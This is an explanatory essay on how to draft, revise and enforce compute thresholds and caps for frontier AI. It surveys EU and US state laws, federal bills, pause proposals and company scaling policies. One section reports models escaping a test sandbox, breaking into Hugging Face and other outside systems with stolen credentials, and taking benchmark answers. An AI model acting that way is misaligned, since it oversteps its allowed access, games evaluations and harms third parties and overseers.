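# Compute Limits for Frontier AI: How to Write Them, Revise Them and Decide Who May Exceed Them

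## Frontier models, training compute and the rules in force

A compute limit is a rule that attaches legal consequences to the amount of computation used to make an AI model. Since 2023, governments have written such rules to single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. So far, developers who exceed a limit have only had to take on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. During 2026, legislators, researchers and many employees of AI companies began to discuss stricter rules that would hold back the most powerful systems until safety work catches up. The principle has wide support, but it still has to be drafted as a rule that companies can follow and regulators can enforce, and much of that drafting concerns compute.

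### What training compute is

A current AI model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At the start of training, these produce gibberish. The developer feeds the model some text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training, builds up general knowledge. The developer then improves the model by training it on smaller, more specialised datasets (fine-tuning) and rewarding it for good answers (reinforcement learning). When people use the finished model, which is called inference, its parameters normally stay fixed.

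Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rate to the car's speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second (a 1 with 15 zeros) would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, the figure in most American rules. Fifty thousand such chips running at full speed would reach it in 23 days.

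OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly 1/300 of 10^26. A single use takes about 3 × 10^11 operations, so training took as many operations as about a trillion uses. A model with hundreds of millions of users can reach that number, and over its lifetime inference may use several orders of magnitude more compute than training. Current laws nonetheless set their thresholds by what goes into making a model and leave out the compute its customers later use.

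The size of a training run may indicate how dangerous a model could be, because performance improves fairly regularly as parameters, data and computation grow together, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The number of operations rises with both parameters and data, since the data has to pass through the parameters. Particular skills can still appear abruptly, and nobody predicts them from the scaling laws. Developers have nevertheless invested heavily in the expectation that the pattern will continue. According to the research that Pistillo and colleagues review, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, doubling every five to six months. Chips became cheaper over that period, but developers increased their use of compute faster than prices fell, so the cost of training rose steeply.

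More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but better methods can achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and some dangers have little to do with a model's size. Legislators like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, because only training runs costing millions of dollars reach it. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that compute should serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with some mechanism for updating the threshold.

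That conclusion supports a compute threshold much more strongly than a compute cap. A threshold is like the weight above which a lorry needs a specially licensed driver and regular inspections. Developers may cross it, but they take on extra duties when they do. A cap is like the weight limit on a bridge, which keeps heavier lorries off unless the haulier obtains a permit by showing that the bridge will hold. A crude number does little harm when crossing it means filing one more report. It does more harm when it decides whether a company may train a model at all, or when a dangerous model falls just below it.

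### How compute entered the law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

By then the European Union had set its own threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, in the AI Act, which the Parliament and Council adopted on 13 June 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", which puts its provider under additional safety duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Most of its rules cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification, and do not depend on training compute.

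California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, combined the 10^26 line in its final version with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, California enacted SB 53, a lighter law built around disclosure, with the same compute line. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and it closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first of these laws to require independent safety audits.

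| Law | Compute line | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

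In December 2026, only the European and Californian rules are binding, and those in New York and Illinois start to apply a few weeks later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the Californian start date, and the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the staggered Illinois dates.

The state definitions are close to identical. The enacted Californian text, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats this almost word for word, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety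 and Education (RAISE)* gives the same figure for New York. All three states place the heavier duties, above all writing, publishing and following a safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally defined this upper tier by compute as well, but switched to revenue when it amended the act.

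Only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 operations when the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote about the Illinois law, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also notes that a developer need not be based in one of these states to be covered. Making a model accessible to people there is enough, so in practice the laws apply to every major developer in the world.

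None of the four laws caps training compute. A company may use as much as it can buy, provided it meets the resulting duties. The federal government has not replaced the compute threshold that Trump revoked, and the administration's 2026 order on frontier models left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency. Federal officials have still intervened against particular models, without applying a published number. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

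A bill now in Congress does contain a compute threshold. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It aims to set a "uniform national standard" on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Above it, duties would increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending, licensed outside bodies would assess the largest companies, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on these matters. The House referred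 it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and in September Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. H.R. 9925 lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so whatever passes will probably be a different bill with many of the same parts.

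### Why stricter limits are under discussion

On 21 July 2026, two days before the FRONTIER Act's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system that OpenAI had kept internal. The company had been measuring their hacking skill in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability that let them reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and took the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was running. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement, days before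 OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second victim of the breach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of speed, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that it might be necessary to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapts. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers escapes by both companies' models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

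These incidents are weaker evidence for a compute limit than they may seem, because bad containment played a large part in them and a smaller model with the same hacking skill could have used the same gap. They count against rules that apply only from a product's launch, since the damage came during internal testing and OpenAI never meant to release one of the two models. They also show how high existing laws set the threshold for reporting. California treats loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, a break-in that hurts nobody qualifies only if it is part of a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or if the model deceived its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of such a catastrophe.

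On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reported 1,324 signatures on 2 August. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems faster than people can understand or control the results. According to the passages in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, society may need to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

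The signatories are not asking anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told *Fortune* that they want the option and do not want a pause. The letter contains no number, no trigger and no authority to apply either, so it does not endorse any particular cap. It matters mainly because the signatories work for companies that earn their money by moving fast.

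More concrete ideas followed within days. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy scenarios, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level are created in a given jurisdiction. Its *How to pace the US frontier* presents options that include a temporary halt on improving frontier models, rules on how companies divide up their compute, and a ceiling on the risk that outside assessors attribute to each company. The group is more confident about the tools than the letter's signers are. It thinks the US government could impose pacing at home today with hardly any preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. It answers the usual objection, that China would catch up, by arguing that Chinese developers learn from American models and steal American methods, so a slower American frontier would slow them too.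 That may well be partly true, but nobody knows how large the effect would be.

The legislators behind the state laws are also asking for more than thresholds. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, negotiated among themselves and open to third-party verification. The five signatories, who include Wiener, still want legislation but expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

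Anyone who wants to write such a limit into law, or into an agreement between companies, has the following work to do, roughly in this order:

1. Turn the safety principle into a rule precise enough to obey and to break.
2. Decide what happens when a developer crosses the compute line.
3. Choose what to measure, and settle which operations count.
4. Set the number, and provide for changing it as methods improve.
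5. Decide whether to restrict how companies use their compute, in particular for AI systems that do AI research.
6. Spell out what a developer must show in order to exceed the limit.
7. Name who judges that evidence and who can order a stop.
8. Find violations, including those in other countries.

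## What turns a safety principle into a rule

A company can obey a rule only if it can tell beforehand what would break it, and a regulator can enforce the rule only if an outsider can tell afterwards that someone broke it. The principle that AI should be developed no faster than it can be made safe meets neither condition. It compares the speed of AI development with the speed of safety work, but neither speed has a unit, and nobody measures progress in safety work on a scale that could be compared with the growth of training runs. People who agree that a model must be safe may still disagree about which harms count, how likely a harm can acceptably be, and whether large benefits can justify it.

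A drafter who wants to make the principle usable has to answer nine questions:

1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. What does it measure?
3. At what number does it apply?
4. What must a developer do, or refrain from doing?
5. By when?
6. On what evidence?
7. Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?
8. What does a breach cost?
9. How does the rule change, and when does it end?

The table gives two sets of answers to these questions, one for a mild rule and one for a strict rule. Both rules are invented, though most of the answers resemble something in a real law or bill. The "safety case" in the strict column is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

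| Question | Mild rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anyone who trains a model |
| Measure | Operations used to train the model | Operations used to train the model and any earlier model it builds on |
| Number | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Duty | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Do not train without a permit |
| Timing | Before release | Before training starts |
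| Evidence | The company's own tests | A safety case that outside evaluators have checked |
| Decider | The company | A federal regulator |
| Cost of a breach | A fine of up to $1 million | Prison for those responsible, loss of the model |
| Change and end | The legislature may amend it | The regulator may lower the number; no end date |

Suppose a large company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The mild rule would let it start tomorrow and release the model once it had published its plan and run its own tests. Under the strict rule, it would need a permit before starting, as would a much smaller firm planning a run a tenth of the size. Both rules are fair readings of the same sentence, so a politician or chief executive can endorse the sentence without taking a position on either rule.

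The answers also constrain one another. A low threshold does little harm if companies only have to file a report, but if they need a permit, the regulator must have enough staff to handle every application. The limit must be defined more precisely if the penalty for exceeding it is prison rather than a fine. And if someone outside the company decides, the evidence must be in a form they can check.

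### Promises to pause

AI companies wrote the first rules of this kind for themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September 2026, quotes three of them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025, Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" in similar circumstances.

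Anthropic's promise was the most detailed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set precautions for each level. Staff had to test for dangerous capabilities each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and also every three months. If a model reached a level before the company had that level's precautions ready, the company would stop scaling until they were.

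That covers more of the nine questions than one might expect from a voluntary document. It has a measure, a number that triggers testing, a duty and a timetable. But Anthropic judged its own evidence, a breach would damage only its reputation, and it could rewrite the policy whenever it chose, as it did in February 2026. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the general commitment to stop alone. Anthropic still promised to delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its reason for the change was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

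That is a serious argument, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made much the same one. It is also a reason not to rely on such promises at all, because a company is under the most pressure to drop its promise when competitors are close behind and it would lose the most by pausing. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objects to the whole arrangement and told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

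Sanders's office goes further, saying that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its words. This overstates the case a little, since Sam Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But OpenAI had published no standard that outsiders could use to judge whether the pause fulfilled the 2025 promise, how long it should last, or what the company had to fix before resuming.

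### Making the promise enforceable

California's SB 53 gives documents of this sort legal force. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities and tests for them, what precautions it takes, how it decides on release and extensive internal use, and how it protects its models from theft. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

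The statute specifies which developers it covers and the numerical cutoff for coverage, but it leaves most other decisions to the developer. It requires each company to have thresholds but does not set them, so two companies could build equally dangerous models, set very different thresholds, and both comply. A company may also revise its framework if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

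This discourages companies from describing their limits exactly, because doing so adds legal risk and the law does not reward it. Suppose one company writes that it will stop training if a model scores above a stated level on a named test of hacking skill. If it carries on regardless, the state can fine it. A competitor that promises to "consider appropriate measures" has given the state almost nothing to enforce. The $1 million fine is also modest, at 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier.

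A limit on the pace of development needs a threshold that the developer cannot move, and SB 53 does not supply one. Its best defence is that it was designed for disclosure. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill a year earlier, and in 2025 nobody could have written a reliable statutory list of tests and passing scores. SB 53 still brings real gains, since researchers and competitors can compare published frameworks, and a company that quietly ignores its own plan now breaks the law.

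### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced the most severe bill before Congress on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its numbers are S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The bill combines a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced AI", and the two parts differ greatly in how precisely they define what they cover.

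*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets no numerical threshold. The first summary from its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

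Read literally, the first branch might have outlawed products already on sale, because current models match people at a broad range of tasks. The sponsors had changed it by the day of introduction. The statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". That is a much higher threshold, but a developer would still have to guess whether a system meets it. Human performance could mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive. What counts as "most domains" depends on how one divides up human thought, and a system may be far better than any mathematician while failing at visual puzzles that children can solve. The second branch is even harder to apply because nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could overthrow humanity.

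The vagueness matters more here than it would in a disclosure law because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but nuclear law deals with materials that can be tested. Uranium counts as highly enriched once 20% of it is uranium-235, and a laboratory can measure that percentage. No equivalent test exists for exceeding human cognition, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to tell ordinary people what it forbids. The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and others who violate the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which protects people who cross the limit without realising it. It also means that every trial could involve a long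 argument about whether the defendant could have known where the limit was.

The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar told reporters the bill is aimed at AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input. Each listed characteristic is easier to test for than superintelligence as a whole. But deception is far too broad unless a regulator narrows it, because most capable chatbots can deceive a person when a role or a test calls for it.

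The pause, by contrast, has a figure that a developer could apply. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the American state threshold. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The pause would therefore stop work well below today's frontier, and its cap is the same number that Europe uses as a threshold.

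After the pause, a company would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced systems. It would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The heaviest penalty for companies is what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes it as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

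Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. But it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Both versions were still in committee after the November midterms, and like the FRONTIER Act, they will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. The bill is still useful to a drafter because it shows that harsh penalties cannot make up for a limit that nobody can identify.

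### When a pause should end

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would start at once and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how fast the government organises itself, and only indirectly on whether anyone has learned to make the models safe. Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate a secretary, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. Trump has resisted stricter oversight of AI, but if he left posts empty he would prolong a pause he opposes. A president eager to end the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue thin rules.

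In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gave no test for deciding when work could resume. That October Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, responded to calls for a pause in an essay on responsible scaling policies (RSPs) like Anthropic's, titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who calls for a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and would do better to campaign for companies to write that condition into their policies. A good policy would then work as a pause with its start and end conditions set in advance.

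Paul Christiano took a position between the two camps when he led the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studied how to keep advanced AI under human control. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he judged that good policies could bring most of the benefit of a pause and make regulation easier. He thought a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce the risk further, but he expected it to be costly and politically difficult, and did not want it to be the only option.

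Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, attacked the policies themselves in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Other dangerous industries start by stating how much risk is acceptable, in terms of likelihood and severity. Campos argued that the AI companies had not done this, and that they had defined their levels so loosely that they could decide later what the levels meant. On that view, a scaling policy's end condition would be only a formality.

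Hubinger's point is sound for anyone drafting a law. Campaigners can reasonably demand that we "stop until we know more" without specifying when the stop should end, but a statute with no end condition stays in force until the legislature repeals it, whether or not its drafters intended that. But Campos was right that the quality of the condition matters more than its presence. Anthropic's 2026 revision supports him, since the company had an end condition and replaced it when it became inconvenient.

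A drafter can tie the end of a pause to a date, an event or a standard. A date is the easiest to apply, but it arrives whether or not the safety work is finished. Another of Sanders's bills, a moratorium on new AI data centres that he introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, relies on an event. It would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would be clear whether that had happened, but the choice would be entirely political, and a deadlocked Congress would keep the ban in place by default. Only a standard links the end of a pause to safety, but it requires evidence and someone to judge it. For a pause meant to let safety work catch up, the most workable form is probably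 a standard combined with a date on which the legislature must vote again.

### The case for starting vague

Still, a rule may not need to be precise from the first day. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, argued in 2024 for what he called if-then commitments, which require certain protections to be in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. He wanted companies to publish rough versions early and improve them through use, because a long search for the perfect standard would leave nothing in force while the models advanced. The early scaling policies support him to some extent. They were full of gaps, but they gave critics like Campos something definite to criticise, and legislators later drew on them.

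The weakness of that approach is that it depends on who does the revising. A company under competitive pressure may use a revision to loosen its limits. A legislature may never revise its limits, leaving a rough draft as the permanent rule.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, compares high-level principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a particular protocol. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies less sure what they must do to comply.

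Principles and rules are two ends of a scale, and Schuett and his co-authors expect the right point on it to vary by requirement and over time. For frontier AI, they recommend starting with principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers meet them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should then become more specific. Schuett and his co-authors base this recommendation on the assumptions that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

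California has so far adopted the first part of this advice more fully than the second. SB 53 lets developers choose their methods, but it does not give a regulator the power to approve or reject them. Without close supervision, each company decides for itself what a principle requires. State officials seem aware of this problem. In September 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times.

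Some parts of a binding compute limit must be precise from the start. A company has to know whether a planned training run would exceed the limit, who can permit it, and what happens if the company goes ahead without permission. The evidence required for permission can be left more general, because methods for testing models change within months and a statute that named particular tests would soon be obsolete.

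### Leaving the detail to an agency

American law usually solves this by having Congress set the threshold and name who decides, then order an agency to write the rest by a deadline. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern closely. Besides the 10^26 compute threshold, the bill sets the amounts that place a developer in a higher tier. A "large" developer took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the amounts are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill also defines a catastrophe, using the same casualty and damage figures as California's law.

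Section 3 assigns most of the remaining work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing the private bodies that assess the largest developers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is big enough to require reassessing its risks. That is a tight schedule, because the Under Secretary would have to follow the ordinary federal procedure of publishing a proposal and taking public comments before issuing a final rule. The Under Secretary would review the framework requirements at least once a year. The official could also raise the compute figure but not lower it, which matters a good deal once methods improve.

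The topics that a framework must cover are close to California's, but a federal official could set a minimum for each. A developer would still identify its own risk thresholds, but they would have to meet any stricter requirement the agency set. This repairs the main defect of SB 53 without writing tests into the statute.

The bill still leaves open how to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. It calls a model's risk acceptable when its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to save 10,000 lives through better medicine but has a one in 100 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model passes on a simple count, although few regulators would license a chemical plant on those terms. An assessor who gave extra weight to the worst outcomes could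 fail the same model. The private bodies would propose their own metrics and methods when they apply for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate. Congress would thus leave the hardest judgement to an agency and the assessors it licenses.

Federal agencies also often miss the deadlines that Congress sets, so a careful drafter decides what applies in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers must publish and follow a framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying if that is later. The statute's list of topics binds them even if the agency has issued nothing, so if the agency is late, the country has roughly California's law and the companies keep building. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, work on advanced AI stays frozen until the rules exist. Delay deprives the public of some protection under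 the FRONTIER Act and developers of their business under the Sanders and Casar bill, so the default also determines which side has reason to press the agency to finish.

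## What crossing a compute line should trigger

A compute line has no effect until the drafter attaches a consequence to it. Crossing it could oblige a developer to do any of these things, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Notify the government.
2. Test the model and publish how it manages the risks.
3. Obtain approval before releasing the model.
4. Obtain approval before training it.
5. Not train it at all.

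Legislators or researchers have drafted a text for each of these consequences. Several of the texts use the same figure, 10^26 operations, but would treat the same model very differently.

### From a notice to a ban

Biden's revoked executive order is the clearest example of a duty to notify. Companies had to tell the government about any planned or ongoing training run above 10^26 operations. They also had to explain how they protected the model's parameters from theft and hand over the results of any red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expected companies to do it anyway because a developer with no results to hand over would look irresponsible. The European Union imposes a similar duty at 10^25 operations and gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission.

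European law also requires a provider above the line to evaluate the model, assess and reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California relies more on publication, requiring large developers to write, publish and follow safety frameworks. In both places the developer can decide when to release the model without official approval.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, goes further but would not require approval. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violators would owe at least $1 million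 a day. A company that violated the act for a year would owe at least $365 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation.

The bill sets no passing mark, however. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that had cooperated with the testing could then release its model immediately, even if the model did badly on every test. The sponsors wanted evidence before deciding on anything stronger. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

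S. 2938 covers a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, but its ban applies only to giving outsiders access. Under the bill, the government could have tested the unreleased OpenAI system involved in the July breach if it was above the compute line, but OpenAI could still have used it internally.

In December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, five senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed letting federal officials block the release of a model. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616, would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The office would design a test of how much a model above 10^26 operations adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The developer would run the test and submit the results.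 Officials could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit release if the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks. A developer refused permission would be entitled to an explanation, a second review and an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill's review power was closer to a veto than to a licence. Officials could choose whether to open a first review, and they could prohibit release only if they notified the developer within five days of finishing it. An overstretched office could let a dangerous model through by missing that deadline. The bill also barred the office from requiring the test for risks other than weapons and hacking, so a model prone to escaping human control could pass if it didn't help with either.

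Approval before training appears mostly in drafts for international agreements, although the Sanders and Casar bill would also make companies submit plans before development. The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and ban larger ones. To get permission, a country would send an international body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve in writing before training began, and either could refuse or demand changes.

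If officials must approve a model before training instead of before release, they can't test the finished model and have only the developer's plans and results from earlier models to judge by. But earlier approval also covers internal testing, which is when the July breach happened.

### Halting construction

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, and contains no training threshold. A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define, or if its capacity exceeded 20 megawatts and it had either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center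 Moratorium Act* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure the federal government approves AI products before release, prevent job losses caused by AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. Future data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and get the consent of the communities around them. Most of these conditions are unrelated to whether a model is dangerous, so Congress could settle the safety question and still leave the moratorium in force because it had not agreed on electricity prices.

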